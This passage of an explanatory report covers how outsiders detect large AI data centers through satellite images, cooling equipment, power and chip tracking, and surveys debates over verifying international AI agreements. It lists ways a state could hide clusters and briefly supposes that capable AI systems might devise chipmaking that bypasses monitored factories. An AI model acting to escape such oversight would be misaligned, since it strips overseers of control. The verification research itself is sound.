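# Finding Large AI Clusters from Afar: Satellite Imagery, Heat, Electricity and Procurement

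## What a large AI cluster looks like from outside

An AI cluster is a group of specialized computer chips connected by a fast network to work on one job, such as training a large language model. A data center is the building or campus that houses, powers and cools these machines. The largest AI data centers can now draw about as much electricity as a city the size of San Diego. Some of their machinery has to sit outdoors, where others can see it. Without the owner's help, outsiders can photograph a site from orbit, measure its warmth, search electricity records, or follow orders for transformers and chillers.

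Several proposed AI laws and treaties would cap or license large concentrations of computing power. Such rules work only if someone can detect undeclared clusters. Whether outsiders can do that, and how small a cluster they can detect, depends first on a cluster's physical characteristics.

### From chip to campus

An AI chip, or accelerator, performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for computer graphics. Google and Amazon design their own alternatives, the TPU and the Trainium. The usual unit of comparison is the H100, NVIDIA's standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One server holds eight H100s, two ordinary processors, memory and network cards. NVIDIA lists this server as 14 inches high, 19 inches wide and 35 inches deep, with a maximum weight of 130 kg.

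Servers stand in racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. In newer designs, the whole rack is the basic machine. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, NVIDIA's GB200 rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts (kW), compared with about 10 kW for a typical rack in a data center without AI. About a thousand such racks on one network make a large cluster.

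A cluster and a data center are not always the same thing. Epoch AI counts buildings as one AI data center if they share an owner or operator and, as a rule of thumb, lie within 10 km of one another, whether or not a network connects them. One data center may therefore hold several clusters, or a cluster beside halls of ordinary cloud servers, so an outside observer who sees the data center still has to infer the cluster.

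Training is the main reason so many chips end up in one place. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent frontier training run at around 10^26 arithmetic operations. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10^15 of the low-precision operations common in such runs each second, so a single chip would need about 1,600 years. A hundred thousand chips would need six days at full theoretical speed, and several weeks in practice. The work also can't be split into independent pieces. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy Estimation* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) explains that each calculation often depends on the output of another, so one slow chip, memory or network link can hold up the rest. Designers therefore put the chips as close together as they can.

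Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, does not require this concentration. By Ostrovsky's figure, one reply takes on the order of 10^14 operations, about a twentieth of a second of an H100's peak output, and users hardly notice how far away the server is. Operators still pack inference chips into the same dense racks because these are cheap and efficient, and because few places have that much power to spare. The size of an inference site therefore depends mostly on cost, unlike that of a training cluster, which follows from the computation.

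### Electricity in

Transmission lines carry power over long distances at more than 100 kilovolts, while lower-voltage distribution lines serve most homes and businesses (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, 2026). A large data center needs more power than distribution lines can supply. A load of 100 megawatts (MW; one megawatt is a thousand kilowatts) equals the demand of about 80,000 American homes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). The engineering firm HDR expects a data center of that size to need its own substation, preferably with two independent feeds from the utility.

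Transformers in the substation cut the voltage to a medium level. Switchgear, the heavy breakers and switches that route current and isolate faults, then sends the power to the separate buildings on the campus. According to IEEE's *Data Center Power*, the power then passes through uninterruptible power supplies (usually battery banks that carry the load until the generators start) and power distribution units to the servers. From above, an American substation usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on top. Chinese substations are often inside a plain rectangular building with cables coming out of it.

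Backup generators, usually diesel, stand beside the halls in a row of rectangular units that may have exhaust stacks. The plans for one of Anthropic's data centers include 238 of them. A site's total generator capacity often matches its peak demand, which makes it a rough gauge of the site's size, but the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup. Some operators also build their own power plant next to the data center, typically with gas turbines, and connect to the grid later.

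### Heat out

Nearly every watt that enters a data center leaves it as heat. Chips do no mechanical work and store almost no energy, so the electricity they use turns into heat, as do the losses in fans, pumps and transformers. A site that draws 100 MW therefore gives off about 100 MW of heat for as long as it runs. NVIDIA lists the heat output of its H100 server as 38,557 British thermal units an hour, or 11.3 kW. This is slightly more than the server can draw, so the figure presumably includes a margin. An owner can choose where the heat goes and in what form, but cannot reduce the amount without computing less or computing more efficiently.

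In modern AI data centers, liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips absorbs their heat. The liquid warms a separate loop of water, which carries the heat out of the computer rooms. The equipment visible outside depends on how the heat is then released. In one common arrangement, an indoor chiller, which works like a refrigerator, moves the heat into another loop of water, and an outdoor cooling tower evaporates part of that water into the air. In another, air-cooled chillers outdoors both cool the water and release its heat into the air. These chillers are long boxes with rows of fans on top that blow outside air over the refrigerant coils. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, each box has 24 fans.

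A dry cooler has fans and coils but no refrigeration, so it works only when the water is warmer than the air. NVIDIA's newest chip, the Rubin, makes this easier because its racks accept cooling water at 45 °C, and the water leaves them hotter still, warmer than the outside air in almost any climate. Operators who use water this warm can do without many of their chillers, but they still need large areas of coils and fans outdoors.

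Ordinary data centers can often manage with air conditioners and big fans, but at 100 kW a rack, the cooling equipment is too large to keep indoors. However, the standard Amazon data center has no obvious cooling fans when seen from above and can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. *Methodology* also predicts that this design will become less workable as racks grow denser.

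### From chips to megawatts

IT power is the electricity the computers draw. Facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Newkirk and colleagues combined measurements of an H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with data from a commercial operator's benchmark runs. They found that the most demanding language-model training averaged 7.7 to 7.8 kW per eight-chip server, about three quarters of NVIDIA's stated maximum of 10.2 kW. That is just under 1 kW per chip, of which the chip itself draws at most 0.7 kW.

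Cooling adds to this power draw. Epoch AI assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, which brings the total to 1.2 to 1.4 kW per H100. Lighter workloads reduce it toward 1 kW. As a rule of thumb, then, a facility draws 1 to 1.4 kW per H100, or 10 to 14 MW for 10,000 H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, uses the round figure of 10 MW.

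The machinery outside may be larger than this rule implies, because builders have to allow for servers running at their rated maximum, or about 1.8 kW per chip at a PUE of 1.4. Metered consumption will be lower than the site's capacity, and Epoch AI puts the average at 60 to 80 percent of it. According to Lawson and colleagues, computers use about half of the electricity in data centers in general and cooling uses another 40 percent, which would imply 2 kW per H100. Those proportions fit a mixed population of data centers better than large new AI sites. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 across its data centers.

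Analysts compare clusters with different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the combined peak speed of all the chips at a site divided by the peak speed of one H100. Epoch AI measures peak speed in 8-bit operations, and an H100 performs 1.979 × 10^15 of them a second. H100e leaves out memory and networking, so two clusters with the same H100e can train the same model at different speeds.

Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the conversion between power and computing capacity changes every year. NVIDIA's Rubin chips are now in full production, and the company advertises a 100 MW site with 40,000 of them that performs 7 × 10^20 8-bit operations a second. Dividing by the speed of an H100 gives about 350,000 H100e, at less than 0.3 kW each. By the same figures, 10,000 H100e would take about 1,130 Rubin chips in sixteen racks.

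| Computing power | Facility power with H100 chips | Facility power with Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 1 to 1.4 MW | about 0.3 MW |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 to 14 MW | about 3 MW |
| 100,000 H100e | 100 to 140 MW | about 28 MW |
| 1,000,000 H100e | 1,000 to 1,400 MW | about 280 MW |

The Rubin column uses the manufacturer's figures for an idealized design, and real sites will probably need somewhat more power. Existing campuses vary widely in power per H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has 946 MW of IT power and 1.11 million H100e, or 0.85 kW each. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has more power (1,037 MW) but fewer H100e (818,000) because Amazon uses its own chips there. A campus with one gigawatt (1,000 MW) of facility power would hold about 600,000 H100e at New Carlisle's rate, 700,000 to a million with H100s, and around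 3.5 million with Rubin chips.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power in one AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest clusters are becoming easier to spot, while a cluster with any fixed amount of computing power is becoming harder to spot. Enforcing a limit set in operations per second therefore means finding smaller buildings each year.

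### Four tasks that often go under one name

"Detecting" an AI cluster may mean finding a site, recognizing it as a data center, recognizing it as an AI data center, or estimating its capacity. A method can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another.

Finding a site means picking its location out of a whole region or country, and analysts rely heavily on tips to decide where to look. Epoch AI's analysts learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They then searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large patch of cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

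A data center is easier to recognize once someone is looking at the right roof. Warehouses and factories can have similar shells, but they rarely combine rows of cooling units, a line of backup generators and a substation. It is harder to tell whether a data center is used for AI, because the chips are out of sight. A lot of cooling around a small floor area is a good clue, because it implies dense racks. Electricity use alone is a poor clue. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a steady load of 10 MW could equally come from a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a large hospital campus. Analysts usually fall back on permits, company statements and the identity of the owner.

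To estimate a site's capacity, an analyst counts and measures the cooling units, works out how much heat they can remove, uses that to estimate IT power, and divides by the power per chip. The last step requires guessing which chips are inside. A 100 MW site holds 70,000 to 100,000 H100e if the racks contain H100s and about 350,000 if they contain Rubin chips, and the roof may look much the same in both cases. Even a correct estimate doesn't show what the chips are computing or, often, who is renting them.

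### Who looks, and for what

Independent researchers look for large AI clusters because little public information about them is available. Epoch AI publishes its estimates for policymakers, investors and the public, and estimated on December 3, 2026 that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power. Regulators want to know about electricity demand, pollution and compliance with permits, but their information is limited. The Congressional Research Service notes that when the US Energy Information Administration ran a pilot survey of energy use at 50 data centers, nine replied. Intelligence services want to know what rival states are building.

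The parties to an agreement on AI would have the most demanding job. According to Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, these parties would have to detect both data centers that break the agreed limits and unauthorized training runs. Some of the tools are national technical means, the arms-control term for a state's own ways of monitoring another state without its cooperation. Satellites are the classic example, but Wasil and colleagues extend the term to energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. They contrast these with inspections, which need the other state's consent, and with reporting devices in chips, which need rules for hardware makers.

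Missing a site matters much more to some of these observers than to others. A researcher who overlooks a 20 MW building can still estimate the industry's total fairly well. But for a government that has accepted limits on the understanding that its rival has too, that building could be the violation it needs to detect. Filled with Rubin chips, it could hold 70,000 H100e.

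## Three views on whether hidden clusters can be found

People who work on AI agreements disagree about whether anyone would find that 20 MW building and how much it would matter if nobody did. Some think a cluster big enough to be dangerous is too big to hide. Others expect the search for buildings to fail at the sizes that matter, so they would track chips from the factory instead. A third group treats the search as one of several sources of evidence and asks how much a cheater could hide from all of them. Few writers hold only one of these views, and one prominent proposal draws on all three.

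### Too big to hide

Scott Alexander states the size argument most plainly in *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The post presents *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project offer as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China slow AI development together although neither trusts the other. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all the existing ones, and gather both in data centers that each side's auditors can inspect. Alexander rates locating the existing chips as only slightly harder than controlling the chip factories, because most of the chips sit in data centers "the size of small cities" that use the output of entire power plants.

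The reasoning is mostly physical. Several hundred thousand chips need so much power and cooling that large equipment sits outdoors, whereas a warehouse full of stolen goods can look like any other warehouse.

The argument also depends on dangerous clusters staying large, and there is some reason to think they will. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a "performance effect", in which the developers with the most computing power still get the best AI out of a better algorithm once it becomes widely known. If an agreement concerns the most capable systems of the day, its verifiers can therefore concentrate on the largest clusters. If it concerns a fixed ability, such as helping someone to design a pathogen, they would have to look for smaller clusters over time, because the computing needed to reach that ability falls every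 year. By the estimate the paper uses, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later.

Alexander expects customer records from companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC to lead investigators to the chips outside the giant sites, and he accepts that a small remainder will stay hidden. Open research can't yet confirm even that "most" chips are in giant sites, though intelligence services presumably know more. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers included only 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch AI more recently estimates that the catalog still covers less than half of AI computing power.

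### Follow the chips

Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, start from the same facts but are much less hopeful. They consider a state prepared to spend billions of dollars on AI and perhaps billions more on deceiving its treaty partners. Such a state would have no reason to build one enormous campus, because it could build twenty sites of 5,000 chips each and link them for a single training run, known as distributed training. Each site would draw about 6 MW. Even if the split added 30 percent to the cost, the state could afford it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone could reliably find sites of that size.

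They also think it is better to track AI chips than to look for buildings. Most data centers contain no AI chips, and a rule requiring countries to declare every data center above, say, 5 MW would cover those that run classified government networks, where few governments would welcome foreign inspectors. The inspectors would only be checking whether a site had AI chips and what those chips were doing, so tracking the chips from the start would be simpler.

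AI chips also come from very few places. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate AI chips, which inspectors can monitor far more easily than all the industrial buildings in a country.

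Tracking would begin at the fabrication plant. Inspectors would follow each chip through testing and packaging to the data center that installs it, and a registry would record its owner and location. Inspectors would then visit the data centers and look for a random sample of the registered chips, with cameras and perimeter controls to catch anyone who moved chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart consider this technically feasible today. The difficulty is political, because inspectors would need to enter places that states usually keep closed.

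A less intrusive version would have the chips report their own location. Servers at known places send a chip a query and time its reply, which limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip signs the reply with a secret key stored inside it. A state that extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that chips secure enough to prevent this were at least two years away, but thought that a tamper-proof box around existing chips, containing a small secure processor, might be quicker.

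Koopmanschap and Barten arrive at a similar preference by asking at what size each part of enforcement stops working. They divide enforcement into stopping the misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored buildings, and finding chips that are already hidden. Inspectors can monitor and track chips individually, so a stricter limit makes the first two parts more expensive but not impossible. Finding hidden chips fails first, because as the limit falls, the target building looks more ordinary and more buildings resemble it. One of the eight proposals they compare would monitor any cluster above 16 H100s, which is two servers. If tracking captures all new chips, investigators have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins.

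That one search is the weak spot of the approach. Millions of AI chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think more work would trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be.

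Tracking also needs the suspected state's cooperation. If a state makes its own chips and refuses to admit inspectors, its rivals can rely only on satellites and spies. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each country's tracking works as intended, and they leave open how the United States and China would check each other's. Scher and Thiergart raise a more distant worry, that very capable AI systems could develop ways of making advanced chips that bypass the monitored factories.

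### One layer among several

Many specialists would monitor both buildings and chips. Wasil and colleagues list ten ways to verify an AI agreement and name at least one way to evade each. For example, builders can put a data center underground and pump its heat into a lake, buyers can hide behind shell companies, and a secretive organization can stay small to reduce the risk of whistleblowers. They therefore propose a "Swiss cheese" model, which combines methods so that each covers gaps in the others. In this view, national technical means are a good starting point because states have long experience with them, but they are weak against deliberate concealment and computing spread over many small sites.

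If three methods each find a hidden site half the time, and their failures are independent, the site escapes all three only one time in eight. But the failures may well be connected. An underground site that releases its heat into a lake escapes both ordinary photographs and thermal images, so a state that uses both gains less than it thinks. Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons, as satellite images and leaks from contractors do.

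Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set a stricter standard for what counts as a layer. They propose six, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They treat satellite images and information from equipment suppliers only as supplements, because a careful state could get around them.

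They still see a use for the supplements, because evading them is itself risky. Suppose a state hides a data center from satellites by building it underwater. Few companies know how to do that, and any employee of the company it hires could talk to a foreign intelligence service. Building underground or disguising the data center as another kind of facility would also cost more and involve more people than building in the open. So satellite images can help catch a cheat even if they never show the site, but only if someone is listening to the people involved. Baker and colleagues note that AI itself may weaken this protection. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, and a project that leaves most of its engineering to AI would have fewer people who could talk.

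Baker and colleagues also explain why verification has to include a search for hidden clusters. Verifiers have to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, that known data centers are not being used for anything else, and that no hidden clusters exist. A sensible cheat will break the agreement where the risk of getting caught is lowest, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest of these three points. Even perfect monitoring of declared sites would not catch a state that trains its models somewhere else.

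Harack, Trager and colleagues see a narrower role for remote methods in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They argue that satellites and intelligence can reveal the broad shape of a rival's investment in computing and power, which makes it harder for a state to leave sites out of its declaration. These methods can't reliably show what the chips are computing, and determining that requires cooperation. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training across many sites will lose little efficiency, so their proposals have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

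The modeling behind Plan A also fits this view, despite Alexander's confident line about small cities. The AI Futures Project expects the two governments to locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips. It argues that a covert project with the remainder would advance slowly enough for the agreement to survive for a time, so the search could succeed without finding every chip. *Additional research for Plan A* calls the modeling of covert projects a best guess and says that team members' intuitions differed.

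In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, urged US intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign AI computing without the other side's cooperation. IFP argued that devices that check how declared chips are used are little help to a government that suspects its rival of running large data centers it has not reported. It also argued that governments may want a deal before such devices are ready, since by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on the technology. In that case, intelligence agencies would have to do much of the verification themselves. IFP proposed combining satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications and human sources with an accounting of the chip supply. Its model is the way US agencies track nuclear material in support of international inspectors.

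### What the dispute turns on

The three views are closer than their headline claims suggest. Scher and Thiergart allow that searching for buildings may work if the sites of concern hold more than about 50,000 chips, and that it may be enough for a government regulating its own companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state would struggle to conceal 100,000 H100e, and that sites above about 10 MW are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them. Alexander relies on customer records. None of them proposes using satellites alone, and Scher and Thiergart would monitor data centers as well as chips.

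They also agree that searching will become less effective over time. Alexander thinks that agreements between distrustful states will become impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware. Baker and colleagues expect that no amount of verification can hold back a particular capability forever, and see its purpose as giving people time to prepare defenses.

The three views disagree mainly about clusters of a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of chips that a state is trying to hide. Their disagreement depends on five questions.

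1. Is each signature distinctive? The size argument assumes that a large cluster looks like nothing else. In fact each method has a reference class, the ordinary buildings or electrical loads that resemble the target and cause false alarms. To settle this, researchers need to measure how many real data centers a method flags (its true positive rate) and how many other buildings it flags by mistake (its false positive rate). The second number matters more than people tend to expect. If a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings and a method wrongly flags one in a hundred, investigators have 1,000 innocent sites to rule out.

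2. How small can a cluster be and still be found? If the answer is 10 MW, satellites can help to enforce a limit of 100,000 H100e for now and are useless for a limit of 16. The answer also has to be compared with a moving target. IFP says that the efficiency of training may be improving at least tenfold a year, and at that rate a model that needs 100,000 chips this year needs 10,000 next year. A fair test would send analysts to look for small data centers whose locations the organizers already know.

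3. Can an owner remove the signatures? An owner may be able to send the heat into a river, generate power on site, divide the cluster or disguise the building. Scher and Thiergart think that a rich state could manage this. Baker and colleagues reply that each trick needs money and accomplices. Much depends on what these measures cost and whether they can all work at once.

4. What does the nuclear record show? Governments have spent decades hiding secret nuclear plants and looking for other governments' plants, which makes this the closest thing to a real trial of remote search. IFP treats the record as encouraging. It supports the idea of layers if tips from people and purchase records exposed most of the plants, and the size argument if satellites did. Either way, the lesson carries over only as far as a data center resembles a nuclear plant.

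5. How much undetected computing power is tolerable? Someone who must find every pair of servers and someone who can live with 1.5 percent of the world's chips in hiding may accept all the same evidence and still disagree about whether the search works. The answer depends on how fast a covert project could advance with a small share of the world's chips, and on whether everyone else would use the larger share to stay ahead of it.

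## What satellite photographs show

The argument that large clusters are too big to hide depends mostly on satellite photographs. Epoch AI publishes the fullest public record of what analysts can learn from them, with dated images of each site and notes on how it made its estimates.

### From a lead to a roof

Epoch AI's analysts usually start with leads from company announcements, news reports, social media, commercial databases and their own older list of GPU clusters. A lead may name only a city or county, as the newspaper report on Amazon in Mississippi did. In that case, the analysts look over the area in free images, or have AI tools search for a document that gives an address.

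Local permits are often the best documents. An American data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and analysts can learn from the permit how many generators the owner plans and how powerful they are. Some applications also contain blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Many local governments post these files online. But permits describe plans, which can change, and publication rules differ between American counties and far more between countries.

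A search for one data center sometimes turns up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, the analysts found Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about.

### Pixels, prices and clouds

The resolution of a satellite image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite program, have pixels 10 meters wide. The satellites return to most places about every five days, and the images are free. They are sharp enough to show a newly cleared field or a large new roof, but a cooling fan 5.5 meters across is about half a pixel wide. In a commercial image with 30-centimeter pixels, the same fan is about 18 pixels wide.

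Halls, substations and generators are usually recognizable at a resolution of 50 centimeters, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The smaller fans on air-cooled chillers show up clearly only at about 30 centimeters or better. These fans distinguish chillers from backup generators, which are also pale boxes standing in rows but have no fans on top. Chillers have a grid of small fans, while cooling towers have a few large ones. A big building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

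Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a single recent one can cost several thousand dollars. Customers can buy an old image from an archive or pay an operator to take a new one. Clouds and smoke cause gaps, especially over rainy regions, but satellites pass often enough that an independent group is more likely to be limited by its budget than by a lack of clear passes. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a page on a Google campus in Nebraska, has five high-resolution images of a site where land clearing began in 2021.

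### When a building starts work

Construction follows a fairly regular order: clearing, foundations, steel, roof, cladding, then cooling and electrical equipment. Analysts date each stage by comparing images. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of land clearing at the Abilene site to the end of May 2024. Thirteen months later, the first building had its chillers and looked nearly finished, and it was probably in full operation by late September 2025.

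The last stage, when the computers start working, is the hardest to see because little changes outdoors. At Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies partly on specks of color over the cooling fans. A satellite camera records each color at a slightly different moment, so only a turning blade leaves colored traces. Water vapor above the towers and cars parked out front are further evidence. At Alibaba's Zhangbei campus, snow lay in some of the fan openings in December 2025, according to Epoch AI data republished by Globaia. Warm air would have melted it, so those chillers were probably idle.

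A building that looks complete may not be operating yet. At the Abilene site, one of the most closely watched data centers in the world, the third and fourth buildings looked complete on March 24, 2026, although fewer cars stood outside them than outside the first two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on April 17, estimated that all four were already operating. Five days later, Oracle, which owns the chips, wrote that 200 MW was operational, about what two buildings use. Epoch AI now estimates that the other two began operating in late May, so for some weeks its published estimate of the site's working capacity was probably about twice the true figure.

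### From fans to megawatts

To estimate a site's size, Epoch AI's analysts use a statistical model of cooling equipment, which they built from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They enter the type of cooling, the number of fans, the diameter of the fans and the floor area of each unit, and the model returns the heat that one unit can remove. The IT power then follows from a simple formula:

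IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from equipment other than computers, such as power supplies and lighting. Its value is between 1 and the peak PUE, which then converts IT power into facility power.

Estimates based on cooling equipment depend heavily on the type of cooling. When the analysts first studied Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook its cooling units for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for the same fan area.

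Even when analysts identify the type of cooling unit correctly, product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be up to twice or as little as half the model's figure, because the same unit removes different amounts of heat under different operating conditions. Actual errors have been smaller. The model nearly matched the true cooling capacity in the two cases where the analysts obtained it. When they compared the model with other figures, such as a power estimate based on a known number of chips, its results were between 77 and 118 percent of those figures. Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so when it estimates 100 MW, the true figure is usually between 71 and 140 MW.

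These results probably make the model look a little more accurate than it is, since the analysts adjusted it to fit the reference cases. A fairer test would use sites not used in the tuning. The formula also gives the most heat a site can remove, which may be well above the heat it produces. In Melbourne, Epoch AI counted 30 chillers on one roof in October 2025 and 53 the following May, more than enough for the 18,400 chips that the operator, Firmus, had announced. Epoch AI based its figure of 41 MW on the chips rather than the chillers.

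### One campus, worked through

In a close-up photograph of one building on Google's Omaha campus, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimated that the towers could together remove 210.5 MW of heat, or about 30 MW each. A permit document gives their capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts, so that flow equals 211.7 MW, within one percent of the model's estimate.

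Dividing the estimated cooling capacity by an overhead between 1 and 1.2 should give 175 to 210 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI lists each building on the campus at 79 MW, less than half as much. Google may have installed spare towers or sized them to cool a later, denser generation of chips on the hottest days, or the towers may also cool machines that aren't used for AI. A photograph of the towers can't show which explanation is right, so even a nearly exact estimate of cooling capacity can leave the power of the AI chips uncertain by a factor of two or more.

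To convert megawatts to H100e, the analysts infer which generation of Google's TPUs is in each building from the date it opened and from estimates of the chips Google owned at the time. They allow three months between the sale of chips and their use.

| Omaha building | Opening date | IT power | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e |
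| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e |

The third building has the same IT power as the first but nearly three times the computing power, and the fifth should have ten times as much. The photographs do not show this difference. If the third building used the full 175 to 210 MW that its towers might allow, it would hold about 250,000 to 300,000 H100e.

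Abilene is easier because the companies have disclosed more. Epoch AI has six estimates of each building's facility power, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147. Crusoe, which built the site, put each building at 103 MW of IT power and 50,000 chips, or 127,000 H100e. In September 2026 Oracle told investors that the six buildings delivered so far represented 618 MW, exactly six times 103. This is good evidence about Abilene, but it mostly shows that two companies in the same project agree. It is little evidence of how well the analysts would have done without the companies' disclosures.

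### Checking what companies announce

Once a data center's location is known, satellite photographs are a good check on what companies say about it. For a Federation of American Scientists study, one trained imagery analyst examined two sites, chosen to show different uses of the photographs. The analyst followed construction at the Ajman data center of Khazna, a builder in the United Arab Emirates, in images from May 2024 to November 2025, and identified the equipment at the original Colossus in Memphis, built by xAI (now SpaceXAI). The analyst considered only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW.

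In October 2024 Khazna announced that it had broken ground in Ajman on a site with 20 data halls of 5 MW each. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed soil. On April 21, 2025 the company reported that the "steel structures" were complete. But a photograph from April 3 shows bare earth where the eastern part of the building would stand, builders still seem to be laying concrete in images from late May and June, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. It had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it was giving December 2026 for the first phase, which fits the images much better.

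At Colossus the analyst identified three substations. The local utility had already marked two of them on a satellite image and given their capacities as 8 MW and 150 MW. The third was about as large as the 150 MW one, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply 150 MW, which agrees with the utility's plan for 300 MW in total. The method required a nearby substation of known capacity for comparison, and the inference was not a real prediction because the utility had announced its plan months before the date of the image. Epoch AI's estimates based on the site's cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW.

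The most important finding at Colossus came from a specially commissioned airplane flight, which by April 2025 had photographed 35 gas turbines at a site where xAI had permission for 15. Anyone relying on the permit would have missed 20 turbines. A satellite could also have photographed them, but only if someone had ordered the image. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

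Photographs can also show little or no construction at an announced site. When Epoch AI checked the seven announced Stargate sites in April 2026, it found construction at six. At the seventh, in Lordstown, Ohio, some land was clear but no large data center was under construction, and the site was mainly a server factory.

The federation's analyst notes that visible-light images can't show the chips, indoor chillers or what the computers are doing, and that thermal images would be needed to see heat. A finished site changes so little that photographs are better for following construction than for monitoring operations. The analyst adds that images taken before the roof goes on may show how the builders have laid out the floor for racks. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on AI computing whom the study cites, argued in 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power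 use are hard to determine from satellite images.

Ownership is often just as hard to determine. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists the campus that the Chinese company VNET is building in Ulanqab at 221 MW and 123,000 H100e. It names ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips but marks both roles as speculative. Epoch AI's analysts worked from images, the cooling model and estimates of which chips were available in China, which shows that they can measure a site without American-style permits. They didn't have to find the site themselves, because VNET had announced the project at a signing ceremony.

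### How much the list covers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* launched the list in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. They held about 2.5 million H100e, or roughly 15 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Some press reports reversed the figure. TechSpot, for example, gave 15 percent as the share held by the hidden sites rather than the listed ones. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported it correctly.

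The list has since grown quickly, to 75 sites in early August 2026, 86 in mid-September and 99 by the end of November. In mid-September, the listed sites had an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. The latest estimate, from December 3, is 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide because both the computing power at the sites and the world total are estimates.

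The 46 percent figure depends partly on which sites Epoch AI chose to cover, so it isn't a detection rate. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and covers the United States better than anywhere else. Much of the remaining 54 percent is probably in data centers that its analysts haven't yet looked for or have decided not to include. The list's growth since 2025 suggests that many large sites are easy to add once someone spends the time. It doesn't show how many sites a full search would miss, especially among those below 100 MW, which Epoch AI expects to be harder to find.

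### Confirming a site and finding one

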